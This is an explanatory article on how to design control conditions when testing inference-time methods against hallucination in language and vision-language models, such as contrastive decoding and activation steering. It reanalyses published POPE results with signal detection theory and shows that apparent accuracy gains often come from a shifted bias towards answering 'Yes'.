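# Control conditions for testing whether inference-time methods reduce hallucination

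## What are inference-time methods against hallucination, and why do they need control conditions?

A language model hallucinates when it produces output that is false or that its input does not support. Inference-time methods try to reduce these errors by changing how a trained model generates text. They take fewer resources than the alternatives because they require no new training data or updates to the model's parameters. Researchers have proposed dozens of them since 2023. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026) reviews 116 works on these methods and their foundations.

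Papers that propose an inference-time method against hallucination usually report a better score on a standard benchmark. But the score can rise for reasons other than the proposed mechanism. Separating these reasons requires control conditions, which are comparison runs that reproduce a suspected side effect of the method but leave out the mechanism being tested.

### How a model picks each word

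A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a score $z(y)$, known as a logit, for every token $y$ in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p(y) = \frac{e^{z(y)}}{\sum_w e^{z(w)}}$$

A decoding method then chooses a token from these probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (Yin, Si and Wang, 2025) gives an example with LLaVA-1.5, an open model that reads images. When asked whether a picture contained a cell phone, the model gave the correct answer, "No", a probability of 91.2% and "Yes" 8.8%. With the same model and picture, greedy decoding answers "No" every time, while sampling answers "Yes" about once in eleven tries.

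People use sampling because greedy decoding produces poor prose. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) reports that methods that maximize probability yield bland text that can get stuck in loops, while plain sampling sometimes draws from a long tail of unlikely tokens whose probabilities are unreliable. It proposes cutting off this tail and sampling from the remaining tokens.

### Two kinds of hallucination

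The simplest account of hallucination in text is that the model is guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares models to students facing a hard exam question. Models guess because training and most evaluations reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. But what counts as an error depends on the task. Huang gives the example of a passage that names the previous holder of an office, and a question about who holds it today. Copying the name from the passage would be faithful to the source but false, while giving the new name would be true but unsupported by the source.

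For models that take images as input, the source is the image, and most research concerns one error, naming an object that is not there. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) includes a caption that puts a woman with a cell phone on a bench, though the photograph has no bench. Rohrbach and colleagues suspected two main causes. A model may misread the image, or it may rely on a language prior, its expectation of which words go together whatever the image shows. Another caption read "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork", but there was no fork. A model given only the preceding words ranked "fork" first as the next word, while a model given only the image predicted a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table, so the fork came from the language prior. Rohrbach and colleagues found that captioning models that hallucinated more also made more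 errors of this kind.

### Contrastive decoding

If language priors cause the errors, one could try to measure the prior and subtract it. Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) developed the technique for this in *Contrastive Decoding*, originally to make text less repetitive and more coherent. They noticed that small language models have the same faults as large ones, but worse. So they ran a large model (the "expert") alongside a small one (the "amateur") and preferred tokens whose log-probability under the large model most exceeded their log-probability under the small one.

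Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*, carried the idea over to images. Their amateur is the same model with a spoiled picture. If $z(y)$ is a token's score in the normal run and $z'(y)$ its score in the weakened run, the new score is

$$z_{\text{cd}}(y) = (1+\alpha)\,z(y) - \alpha\,z'(y) = z(y) + \alpha\,[z(y) - z'(y)]$$

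where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the contrast, usually 1. Suppose the normal run wrongly scores "Yes" half a point above "No", and the weakened run scores it a point and a half above. The contrast gives $0.5 + (0.5 - 1.5) = -0.5$, and the answer flips to "No", as it should. Had the weakened run leaned towards "No", the same arithmetic would have pushed the answer further towards "Yes".

An idealised case shows how the formula is meant to work. Suppose a token's normal score is the sum of a prior part and an image part. If the weakened run keeps the prior part and loses the image part, the formula leaves the prior part unchanged and multiplies the image part by $1+\alpha$. This reduces the prior's relative influence but doesn't remove it. To remove it completely at $\alpha = 1$, the weakened run would have to contain the prior part at double strength. The weakened run should therefore ideally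 exaggerate hallucinations, and the three best-known methods, all from 2023 and 2024, try to achieve this in different ways.

Leng and colleagues' visual contrastive decoding (VCD) adds random noise to the image. They reasoned that a model relies more on its priors when it can make out less of the image. In their example, the image shows a black banana among other fruit, and as the noise grows, "black" loses probability and the model favours "yellow" and "green". They also found that noise made models name more absent objects, specifically ones that are common in the training photographs or that usually appear beside something in the picture.

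Instruction contrastive decoding (ICD) alters the prompt and keeps the image unchanged. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models with Instruction Contrastive Decoding* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) puts a role such as "You are a confused object detector" before the instruction. Such prefixes raised the rate of hallucinated objects. Prefixes meant to make the model more confident also raised it, but by less. The paper's formula is $z(y) - \lambda z'(y)$, which omits the factor $1+\alpha$ on the normal run. With $\lambda = \alpha/(1+\alpha)$, it ranks the tokens in the same order as the version with that factor, so both give the same output under greedy decoding. Under sampling, the version with the factor is less random because it multiplies every score by a number above one.

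Huo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Introspective Decoding*, objected to both designs. They argued that disturbing the whole input may add untargeted uncertainty instead of the particular hallucinations one wants to subtract. Their method (SID) instead removes image tokens inside the model. An image enters the model as a few hundred tokens, and after the early layers SID keeps only those that receive the least attention. When the question concerns a cup in the foreground, the remaining tokens mostly show the background. The second run therefore keeps some of the scene but loses the cup, so it should favour things that merely tend to appear in such scenes. It also takes less compute because it has fewer tokens to process.

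All three methods add a further rule, the plausibility constraint, which discards every token whose probability in the normal run falls below a fraction $\beta$ of the most likely token's:

$$\mathcal{V}_{\text{head}} = \{\, y : p(y) \ge \beta \max_w p(w) \,\}$$

The constraint was originally meant to prevent errors caused by the subtraction. In one example from Li and colleagues, the nonsense token "NetMessage" had the highest contrast in the vocabulary. The large model gave it a probability of about three in a billion, but the small model gave it a far lower one, and the contrast depends only on the ratio of the two. The opposite error occurs when a token is easy to predict. After "unic", both models are nearly certain of "orn", so the contrast for the correct ending of "unicorn" is close to zero and bad alternatives score higher. The constraint removes "NetMessage" for being too unlikely,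 and it leaves only one candidate when the large model is nearly certain, so the contrast no longer matters. Leng and colleagues adopted the constraint, with $\beta = 0.1$, because a model given a noisy picture still gets grammar and common sense right, and penalizing all its predictions would penalize those too. In the cell-phone example, this sets the minimum probability at 9.12%, which excludes "Yes" at 8.8%.

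Later methods mostly keep the same template and change the corruption. In *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) write VCD, ICD and SID as instances of the formula above. *Mask What Matters* (2026) proposes an object-aligned form of visual contrastive decoding. The survey *Beyond Tokens* (2026) lists several more variants, including one for text-only models that contrasts the model with a partly masked copy of itself.

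### Activation steering

Activation steering intervenes earlier, in the numbers that pass from one layer of the model to the next. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, studied a common recipe. One runs the model on $N$ questions, each with an answer that shows some behaviour and an answer that shows its opposite, records the internal states $h^+_i$ and $h^-_i$ at a chosen layer, and averages the differences. During generation one adds a multiple of the result, rescaled to a standard length $\tilde v$, to the state $x$:

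$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h^+_i - h^-_i\right), \qquad x' = x + \alpha\,\tilde v$$

A negative $\alpha$ steers away from the behaviour. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, an early application to truthfulness, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) identified the attention heads (small components within each layer) whose output best separated true answers from false ones, and shifted only those heads in the "truthful" direction at every token. On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions built around common misconceptions, the Alpaca model's truthfulness rose from 32.5% to 65.1%. Interest has since grown. Of the works in Huang's review, 48 concern internal states and 29 of those date from 2026, though the tally partly reflects the review's emphasis on steering.

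### POPE and CHAIR

Most of the evidence on image models comes from two benchmarks. Both rely largely on MSCOCO, a collection of everyday photographs in which annotators marked 80 kinds of objects.

POPE tests for object hallucination with yes/no questions. In *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Li, Du and colleagues (2023) wrote six questions for each of 500 photographs, of the form "Is there a chair in the image?". Three name an object that is present and three name one that is absent. The test has three versions, which differ in how the absent objects are chosen. The random version picks them by chance, the popular version uses the most frequent objects in the dataset, and the adversarial version uses the objects that most often appear alongside those in the photograph, which makes them the hardest to reject. Each version therefore has 1,500 questions with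 the answer "Yes" and 1,500 with the answer "No". The "Yes" questions are the same in all three. Leng and colleagues used three image collections in this way, for 27,000 questions in total.

The main score is F1. Precision $P$ is the share of "Yes" answers that are right, recall $R$ is the share of present objects that get a "Yes", and

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Researchers also report accuracy and, less consistently, the yes-rate, which is the share of all questions that the model answers "Yes". The yes-rate deserves more attention because a bias toward "Yes" can raise F1. In the first POPE experiments, MultiModal-GPT answered "Yes" to every question in the popular and adversarial versions and scored an accuracy of 50% and an F1 of 66.7. A model that always answered "No" would have the same accuracy but an F1 of zero.

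The labels also contain errors. In *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) rechecked all 500 photographs and found that 9.3% of the "Yes" labels were wrong, such as a scooter labelled as a motorcycle, and another 13.8% were ambiguous. For the "No" labels, the figures were 1.7% and 4.3%. On balance, the errors favour a model that leans towards "Yes". Correcting the labels changed the ranking of models by F1 considerably. Many of the models also answered more than 90% of both kinds of question correctly, which leaves little room for a new method to show an improvement.

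CHAIR scores free captions instead. Rohrbach and colleagues defined it in two forms, one per object and one per sentence (per caption, in later use):

$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{hallucinated objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}}, \qquad \text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{captions with a hallucinated object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

Lower CHAIR scores are better. A program uses a synonym list to match the caption's words to the 80 MSCOCO objects, then compares those objects with the image's annotations and human-written captions. The caption with the bench mentions a person, a phone and a bench, so its CHAIR$_i$ is one third and its CHAIR$_s$ is 1. Neither score counts objects that the caption leaves out. The wording of the request also affects the score. When Li and colleagues asked the original LLaVA for a "brief description" instead of a "short caption", CHAIR$_i$ rose from 10.5% to 18.8%,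 and the average caption grew from 64 to 91 words.

### Why a better score is not enough

Leng and colleagues reported that VCD raised F1 on POPE by up to 7.4 points over plain sampling. Besides subtracting a prior, VCD discards unlikely tokens, and its factor $1+\alpha$ can spread the scores further apart. Its weakened run may also favour one answer for reasons unrelated to the picture. Any of these could change F1, and the 7.4-point gain alone doesn't show which did.

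Five side effects are plausible enough to need testing. A method may shift the balance of answers by making the model say "Yes" more often. Yin and colleagues obtained gains like those of contrastive decoding on POPE by adding "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt. A method may also reduce randomness, as the plausibility constraint does when it removes less likely answers before sampling. It may shorten captions, which gives the model fewer chances to name a wrong object. With the method in *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA* (2026), CHAIR fell while the average caption shrank from 61 words to 30. At the extreme, a method may make the model refuse to answer. A model that replies "I have no comment" to everything states no falsehoods, so Li and colleagues used truthfulness multiplied by informativeness as their main measure. Finally, a method may disturb the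 model more generally, because a large enough push to its internal state may change its answers whatever the direction of the push. Raj found that even steering that passed a check on three general benchmarks could damage abilities outside them.

A gardening example shows why controls are needed. Someone dissolves a new fertiliser in water and pours a litre a week on one row of tomatoes. That row grows taller than the row beside it, but it also got more water. A third row should therefore get the same litre of water without the fertiliser. If the third row grows as tall as the first, water is enough to explain the result, and the experiment offers no evidence for the fertiliser, though it might still help in poorer soil. If the first row grows taller than the third, water alone doesn't explain the result, but something else in the mixture might.

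A suitable control for a decoding method is a run that shifts the yes-rate, narrows the sampling, or shortens the captions by the same amount as the method does, but without any contrast between a normal and a weakened run. Bendre and colleagues built their controls this way, removing the contrastive term while preserving its effect on the output. If a control changed the output much less than the method did, it would probably perform worse, and the comparison would show very little about whether the contrast itself helps.

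## How can accuracy rise when a model tells true from false no better?

Whether a model answers "Yes" to a yes/no question depends on the strength of the evidence for "Yes" and the threshold for giving that answer. The margin, which is the score of "Yes" minus the score of "No", measures the evidence. Under greedy decoding, the model answers "Yes" whenever the margin is positive.

A model might answer six questions about one photograph with margins of 3, 1 and −1 for three objects in the picture and −2, −4 and −5 for three absent objects. It gets five answers right and misses the object with a margin of −1. Adding 1.5 to every margin, regardless of what the picture shows, makes all six answers right. Adding 3 instead pushes one absent object above zero, and the score drops back to five. The model separates the two groups equally well in all three cases, because every present object ranks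 above every absent one. Accuracy changes only because the shift changes which margins are above zero.

### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory measures these two things separately. It comes from psychophysics, where an observer reports whether a faint signal was present, saying "yes" when the evidence exceeds a threshold. Suppose the evidence forms two bell curves of equal width, one for trials with a signal and one for trials without. The observer's sensitivity, $d'$, is the distance between the curves' centres in standard deviations. The criterion, $c$, is the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between those centres. On POPE, the signal is an object's presence in the image and the evidence is the margin.

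Two rates are enough to compute both quantities. The hit rate $H$ is the share of "Yes" answers on questions about present objects, and the false-alarm rate $F$ is the share of "Yes" answers on questions about absent ones. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, give the standard formulas:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

The function $z$ turns a rate into a number of standard deviations, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% about −1. A model with a hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16% has a $d'$ of 2 and a $c$ of 0. A model with rates of 50% and 2.3% also has a $d'$ of 2, but its $c$ is 1, and a positive $c$ means that a model is biased towards answering "No". The two models tell present from absent objects equally well, but on a test with equal numbers of each, the first has an accuracy of 84% and the second 74%.

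Two models with nearly the same accuracy can also behave in opposite ways. Dong and colleagues evaluated two open models, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini, on a benchmark of when to call an external tool. Their balanced accuracies, which give equal weight to cases that need the tool and cases that don't, were 0.65 and 0.64. Gemma-2-9b rarely called the tool, even where it should have, while Phi-3.5-mini called it in most cases, including many where it should not have.

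*How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (Rayeed, Ma and colleagues, 2026) applied the same formulas to 18 models that were asked whether two photographs showed the same animal. Seventeen of the 18 were biased towards answering "Yes", and the bias grew stronger as the pairs got harder. The researchers adjusted the rates slightly before using the formulas, because $z$ is infinite when a rate is exactly 0 or 1.

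### Recovering the two rates from published scores

Papers that report accuracy and the yes-rate on POPE often leave out the hit and false-alarm rates. But half the questions have the answer "Yes", so the first pair of numbers determines the second. Write $a$ for accuracy and $y$ for the yes-rate. The model is right on a share $H$ of the questions about present objects and on a share $1-F$ of those about absent objects, so

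$$a = \tfrac{1}{2}H + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-F), \qquad y = \tfrac{1}{2}H + \tfrac{1}{2}F$$

Adding the two equations gives $a + y = H + \tfrac{1}{2}$, and subtracting the first from the second gives $y - a = F - \tfrac{1}{2}$. Therefore

$$H = y + a - \tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad F = y - a + \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Yin and colleagues published accuracy and yes-rates for LLaVA-1.5-7B with and without VCD. Both runs used greedy decoding, so sampling does not affect the comparison. The last four columns of this table are calculated from their figures and do not appear in their paper. COCO and GQA are two of the image collections used for POPE.

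| POPE version | Run | Accuracy | Yes-rate | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, random | Greedy | 87.1% | 39.2% | 76.3% | 2.1% | 2.75 | 0.66 |
| COCO, random | VCD | 88.6% | 46.4% | 85.0% | 7.8% | 2.46 | 0.19 |
| COCO, popular | Greedy | 85.8% | 40.4% | 76.2% | 4.6% | 2.40 | 0.49 |
| COCO, popular | VCD | 86.2% | 48.8% | 85.0% | 12.6% | 2.18 | 0.05 |
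| COCO, adversarial | Greedy | 83.6% | 42.6% | 76.2% | 9.0% | 2.05 | 0.31 |
| COCO, adversarial | VCD | 81.9% | 53.1% | 85.0% | 21.2% | 1.84 | −0.12 |
| GQA, adversarial | Greedy | 80.9% | 54.0% | 84.9% | 23.1% | 1.77 | −0.15 |
| GQA, adversarial | VCD | 78.0% | 63.3% | 91.3% | 35.3% | 1.74 | −0.49 |

The three COCO versions share their "Yes" questions, so if the arithmetic is right, each method's hit rate should be the same in all three. The calculated rate is 76.2% or 76.3% for greedy decoding and 85.0% for VCD.

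On COCO-random, VCD raises accuracy by 1.5 points. The model finds about 130 more of the 1,500 present objects, but it also claims to see about 85 more of the 1,500 absent ones, which nearly quadruples its false claims from about 32 to 117. The difference of 45 questions is the whole gain, before any allowance for sampling error. If hallucination means naming an object that is not there, VCD made the model hallucinate more on this test, although it was designed to reduce hallucination. There is no sign of better recognition either, since $d'$ falls from 2.75 to 2.46. Accuracy rose because the criterion moved most of the way to the midpoint.

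VCD adds almost nine points to the hit rate in all three COCO versions. It also raises the false-alarm rate, by 5.7 points in the random version, 8.0 in the popular version and 12.2 in the adversarial version, where the absent objects are the most plausible. As a result, accuracy rises by 1.5 points in the random version and 0.4 in the popular version, but falls by 1.7 in the adversarial version.

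On GQA-adversarial, the model already leaned towards "Yes", and VCD pushed it further. Accuracy fell by 2.9 points, although $d'$ barely moved, from 1.77 to 1.74. Shifting the criterion by the same amount with $d'$ held constant would have lowered accuracy to 78.4%, so the shift accounts for 2.5 of the 2.9 points lost. Yin and colleagues similarly concluded, from the yes-rates alone, that VCD helps on POPE when the model starts out answering "Yes" too rarely. Dong and colleagues, who moved the criterion deliberately, found the same dependence on the starting point in quite different tasks.

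That starting point can change with the prompt. *Represented but misread* (2026), which applied signal detection theory to language models' judgements of texts, attributes the criterion to the model and the prompt together.

A second set of figures for LLaVA-1.5-7B illustrates this. *CAST* (2026), which proposes using captions to steer the model's attention to the image, reports all the answer counts on POPE's popular version. Without the method, the model answered "Yes" to 54.5% of the questions, compared with 40.4% in the experiment by Yin and colleagues. Accuracy was almost the same, at 86.2% and 85.8% respectively. The two setups may differ in prompt or photographs, but a push towards "Yes" would tend to lower accuracy in the first and raise it in the second.

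### Why neither balanced questions nor F1 prevent this

POPE's equal split of questions does stop a model from scoring above 50% by giving one answer throughout. It doesn't stop a model from gaining by a change of threshold. If the two bell curves have equal width, accuracy on a balanced test is

$$a = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{d'}{2} - c\right) + \Phi\!\left(\tfrac{d'}{2} + c\right)\right]$$

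where $\Phi$ reverses $z$ and turns standard deviations back into rates. For any given $d'$ above zero, accuracy is highest at $c = 0$. With a $d'$ of 2.75, LLaVA under greedy decoding could have reached 91.5% on COCO-random by moving its threshold alone. That is 4.4 points above its actual score and about three times the gain from VCD. Any method that happens to push the model in the right direction can collect part of this.

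The equal split also determines how much each kind of error affects accuracy, and the split may be different elsewhere. If the rates from COCO-random stayed the same, VCD would be more accurate than greedy decoding only where more than about 40% of the objects asked about were present. With 10% present, greedy decoding would be right 95.7% of the time and VCD 91.5%.

F1, the main score on POPE, makes matters worse because it leaves out correct "No" answers. On a balanced benchmark it depends only on accuracy and the yes-rate:

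$$F_1 = \frac{2H}{1 + H + F} = 1 - \frac{2(1-a)}{1+2y}$$

At the same accuracy, a higher yes-rate therefore always means a higher F1. In one of the sampling experiments by Yin and colleagues, on the adversarial version of a third image collection, A-OKVQA, LLaVA-1.5-7B had an accuracy of 74.8% with and without VCD. But with VCD, its yes-rate rose from 55.9% to 62.8%, and its F1 rose from 76.2 to 77.6. The hit rate and the false-alarm rate each rose by 6.9 points. On COCO-adversarial with greedy decoding, VCD lowered accuracy by 1.7 points, but the formula gives an F1 of 82.3 without VCD and 82.4 with it.

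### When a change in $d'$ is misleading

The fall in $d'$ on COCO-random could come at least partly from VCD making LLaVA's criterion more lenient, rather than from damage to the model's ability to recognise objects. $d'$ assumes that the evidence for present and absent objects is equally spread out, which may well be false. Some present objects are large and obvious while others are tiny or half hidden, so their margins could vary more. In that case $d'$ changes when the criterion moves, even if the two curves stay where they are. *Correcting for unequal variance in signal detection models using response time* reports that $d'$ tends to come out too high for a conservative criterion and too low for a lenient one, so some fall was to be expected from the shift alone.

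Levi, Danino and colleagues (2026), in *Reject common measures like d′ and Corrected Recognition, embrace da*, simulated memory experiments in which two conditions had identical sensitivity and differed only in bias. A test at the usual threshold should find a difference in sensitivity 5% of the time. With unequal spread, 100 participants and 256 trials per condition, tests based on $d'$ found one almost every time. Raw accuracy has the same weakness, and collecting more data makes a false finding more likely. The problem has also misled researchers outside the laboratory, where a well-known claim that it is better to show eyewitnesses suspects one at a time rested on a measure that mixed sensitivity with bias.

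Unequal spread also occurs in language models. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) put factual questions to three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, for 168,000 trials in total. The "signal" was a correct answer, so the results don't carry over directly to objects in images. The evidence was the average log-probability that the model gave to the tokens of its answer. The spread for incorrect answers was 0.52 to 0.84 times the spread for correct ones.

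Cacioli also tested the prediction that changing the temperature would move the criterion and leave sensitivity constant. Temperature is a number that divides every score before the softmax, so a high value makes sampling more random. The criterion did move, but measured sensitivity also rose with temperature, while accuracy fell, in one model from 59.2% to 33.6%. Higher temperatures had spread the probabilities of right and wrong answers further apart without adding to the model's knowledge. A decoding method that changes the randomness of the output could likewise shift both the criterion and measured sensitivity for reasons unrelated to the model's ability to tell true from false.

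How much of the fall on COCO-random could unequal spread explain? On the usual bell-curve model, the ratio of the two spreads equals the change in $z(H)$ divided by the change in $z(F)$ when only the threshold moves. A ratio of 0.52, the bottom of Cacioli's range, would explain all of it. The data from Yin and colleagues permit a rough estimate for LLaVA itself, because one of their controls lowers the threshold for "Yes" and does nothing else. For the 7B model it implies a ratio of about 0.75. Levi and colleagues recommend a measure that takes the ratio $s$ into account:

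$$d_a = \sqrt{\frac{2}{1+s^2}}\;\bigl[z(H) - s\,z(F)\bigr]$$

With $s = 0.75$, this falls from 2.54 to 2.38 under VCD, a little over half the fall in $d'$. So there may be some real loss, though $s$ is estimated from very few points. For the larger LLaVA-1.5-13B, we don't need to assume any loss, because $d'$ fell from 2.74 to 2.60 under VCD and to 2.57 under the control that only moved the threshold.

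The same caution applies to a rise in $d'$. With *CAST*, false claims on the popular version fell from 274 to 120 and hits fell from 1,360 to 1,277, which raised $d'$ from 2.23 to 2.45. But the model also became more conservative, and a ratio of 0.75 would halve the improvement.

### The full trade-off curve

A safer measure uses every threshold rather than one. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves from the highest margin among the questions to the lowest. It starts where the model never answers "Yes" and ends where it always does. A change of criterion moves the model along its curve, whereas better discrimination raises the curve, giving more hits at the same false-alarm rate.

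The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen present object has a higher margin than a randomly chosen absent one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. For the six questions about the photograph, it is 1 before and after each shift. It requires no assumption about bell curves, but it describes only the evidence used to calculate it. This area was the sensitivity measure that rose with temperature in Cacioli's experiment.

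Levi and colleagues found that the area can also be biased when researchers draw the curve from a few points. The straight lines between the points leave out part of the area, and how much depends on where the points lie. This is hard to avoid with human subjects, who rate their confidence on a short scale. But a language model provides a separate margin for every question, so a POPE version with 3,000 questions gives up to 3,000 cut-offs. Researchers have to take the margins before applying the plausibility constraint, because the constraint deletes one of the two answers whenever the model is confident enough in the other.

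For contrastive decoding, the area also provides evidence about the proposed mechanism. If $m$ is the margin in the normal run and $m'$ the margin in the weakened run, the contrast produces a margin of $(1+\alpha)m - \alpha m'$. If the weakened run leaned towards "No" by the same amount on every question, the contrast would multiply every normal margin by $1+\alpha$ and add a constant. This can raise accuracy but leaves the ranking, and hence the area, unchanged. For the area to grow, $m'$ has to vary between questions. Among questions with the same normal margin, the weakened run would have to favour "Yes" more strongly for absent objects than for present ones.

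## Does the method beat a simple push towards one answer?

An answer-balancing control pushes the model towards one answer, using a rule that doesn't depend on the individual case. It tests whether a method improves results more than shifting the decision threshold would.

### Which way does the weakened run push?

If the weakened run exaggerates hallucinations as intended, the model should answer "Yes" about absent objects on POPE more often in that run than in the normal one. Yin and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5-7B leaned strongly towards "No" when it saw only VCD's noisy images. On COCO-random, the noise lowered its yes-rate from 39.2% to 28.2% and its accuracy from 87.1% to 76.7%. These figures imply that the hit rate fell from 76.3% to 54.9% and the false-alarm rate from 2.1% to 1.5%, so the model missed many more objects but reported slightly fewer absent ones. On GQA-adversarial,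 the false-alarm rate also fell, from 23.1% to 19.8%.

SID's weakened run also leaned towards "No", although two of its published figures can't both be right. The paper reports a yes-rate of 23.6% and an accuracy of 79.0%, but on a balanced test, a model with that yes-rate can reach an accuracy of at most 73.6%.

Subtracting a run that leans towards "No" pushes the final answer towards "Yes". Yin and colleagues think that noise only hides parts of the picture. In their example, LLaVA wrongly counted four uncut fruits in a clean image, and its count dropped to three, then two, then zero as they added noise. The noise therefore didn't exaggerate the error, and VCD still answered "four".

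Other ways of weakening the model push its answers in different directions. Liu, Deng and Zach (2025), in *Energy-Guided Decoding for Object Hallucination Mitigation*, removed the image and found high yes-rates on the GQA questions. ICD, which changes only the prompt, shifted LLaVA's answers slightly towards "No" in experiments by Bendre and colleagues. The direction seems to depend on how a method weakens the model, so researchers have to measure it for each method.

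### Two controls that favour "Yes"

Yin and colleagues built two controls. The first adds "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt. The second keeps the original prompt but sets the output to "Yes" whenever the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" differ by less than a chosen threshold $\tau$.

The $\tau$ rule may look like a special treatment for uncertain cases, but it does the same thing as adding a constant to every margin. Suppose the two probabilities add up to one, as they do in the cell-phone example. If the margin is $m$, then

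$$p(\text{Yes}) - p(\text{No}) = \frac{e^m - 1}{e^m + 1}$$

The size of this difference is below $\tau$ exactly when

$$|m| < b, \qquad b = \log\frac{1+\tau}{1-\tau}$$

The model now says "Yes" whenever $m + b > 0$, or equivalently $m > -b$. Questions with a positive margin already get a "Yes", so the rule only changes answers with margins between $-b$ and 0. With $\tau = 0.4$, $b$ is about 0.85. The cell phone had a margin of −2.34, so $\tau$ would have to exceed 0.824 to turn that correct "No" into a "Yes". Because the rule adds the same constant to every margin, it doesn't change the ranking of present and absent objects.

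The next table shows accuracy on COCO under greedy decoding, with the yes-rate in brackets. QwenVL is an open model from Alibaba.

| Model | POPE version | Greedy | VCD | SID | Prompt | $\tau$ rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Random | 87.1 (39.2) | 88.6 (46.4) | 87.9 (42.4) | 87.6 (40.2) | 89.6 (44.2) |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Popular | 85.8 (40.4) | 86.2 (48.8) | 85.1 (45.1) | 86.2 (41.6) | 87.3 (46.5) |
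| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Adversarial | 83.6 (42.6) | 81.9 (53.1) | 82.3 (47.9) | 83.7 (44.0) | 83.6 (50.1) |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | Random | 86.7 (38.7) | 89.2 (44.4) | 87.2 (42.5) | 90.2 (45.7) | 90.0 (48.8) |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | Popular | 86.0 (39.4) | 87.3 (46.3) | 85.1 (44.6) | 88.4 (47.5) | 88.6 (50.2) |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | Adversarial | 84.3 (41.0) | 83.8 (49.7) | 82.9 (46.9) | 84.5 (51.3) | 83.9 (54.9) |
| QwenVL-Chat-7B | Random | 85.9 (37.8) | 87.7 (40.6) | 86.5 (39.9) | 87.3 (41.5) | 88.2 (43.8) |
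| QwenVL-Chat-7B | Popular | 85.6 (38.2) | 87.1 (41.2) | 85.3 (39.8) | 86.8 (42.3) | 87.4 (44.8) |
| QwenVL-Chat-7B | Adversarial | 84.0 (39.7) | 84.5 (43.7) | 83.2 (42.5) | 84.1 (45.2) | 84.8 (48.4) |

The $\tau$ rule beats both VCD and SID in all nine rows, though sometimes by very little. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, it finds almost as many present objects as VCD (hit rates of 83.8% and 85.0%, respectively) and makes fewer false claims in every version.

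The evidence from the prompt is more mixed. The prompt beats SID in eight rows, but it beats VCD in only four and ties with it in one. With LLaVA-1.5-7B, the prompt raised the yes-rate by at most 1.4 points, while VCD raised it by 7 to 10, so those rows are a weak test of VCD. With LLaVA-1.5-13B, the prompt raised the yes-rate slightly more than VCD did and was more accurate on all three versions. VCD's strongest results are with QwenVL, where the prompt again raised the yes-rate slightly more, but VCD was 0.3 or 0.4 points more accurate, a difference of about ten questions out of 3,000.

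All three models start out saying "Yes" too rarely on COCO, at least by POPE's labels. On the A-OKVQA and GQA image collections, LLaVA starts closer to balance, and the same push has less to gain. These are the figures for LLaVA-1.5-7B:

| Collection | POPE version | Greedy | VCD | SID | Prompt | $\tau$ rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-OKVQA | Random | 88.6 (45.1) | 86.8 (52.0) | 88.6 (48.7) | 89.0 (45.9) | 89.0 (51.3) |
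| A-OKVQA | Popular | 85.2 (48.5) | 82.6 (56.2) | 84.1 (53.2) | 84.8 (50.1) | 82.6 (57.7) |
| A-OKVQA | Adversarial | 78.8 (54.9) | 75.5 (63.6) | 77.8 (59.1) | 78.3 (56.6) | 75.0 (65.3) |
| GQA | Random | 89.4 (45.5) | 88.0 (53.6) | 88.8 (49.1) | 89.4 (47.0) | 89.4 (52.9) |
| GQA | Popular | 84.0 (50.8) | 82.5 (59.1) | 82.9 (55.0) | 83.2 (53.1) | 79.8 (62.5) |
| GQA | Adversarial | 80.9 (53.9) | 78.0 (63.3) | 79.9 (57.8) | 80.5 (55.9) | 76.4 (65.9) |

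VCD lowers accuracy in all six rows, and in all six for the 13B model. The $\tau$ rule lowers accuracy in ten of those twelve cases, by up to 6.3 points. Accuracy only roughly follows the pattern Yin and colleagues describe, in which it rises until the answers are balanced and falls afterwards. On A-OKVQA-popular, the prompt moved the yes-rate from 48.5% to an almost balanced 50.1%, but accuracy fell by 0.4 points, so the best threshold there evidently lies slightly on the "No" side.

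In several of these rows VCD was more accurate than the $\tau$ rule, usually because the rule had pushed the answers further past an even split between yes and no. GQA-popular is harder to explain that way. VCD's hit rate there was 91.6% and the rule's 92.3%, but their false-alarm rates were 26.6% and 32.7%, so VCD made about 90 fewer false claims and missed about 10 more objects that were present. On GQA-random the rule did better on both rates. VCD may do something useful on some sets of questions that a constant does not, but the advantage isn't consistent.

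Results on MME, a different benchmark that tests perception and reasoning with yes/no questions, fit the same explanation. Yin and colleagues report that LLaVA showed no initial bias on MME. VCD lowered its perception score from 1,475 to 1,390, and SID lowered it to 1,396.

### A constant matched to the method

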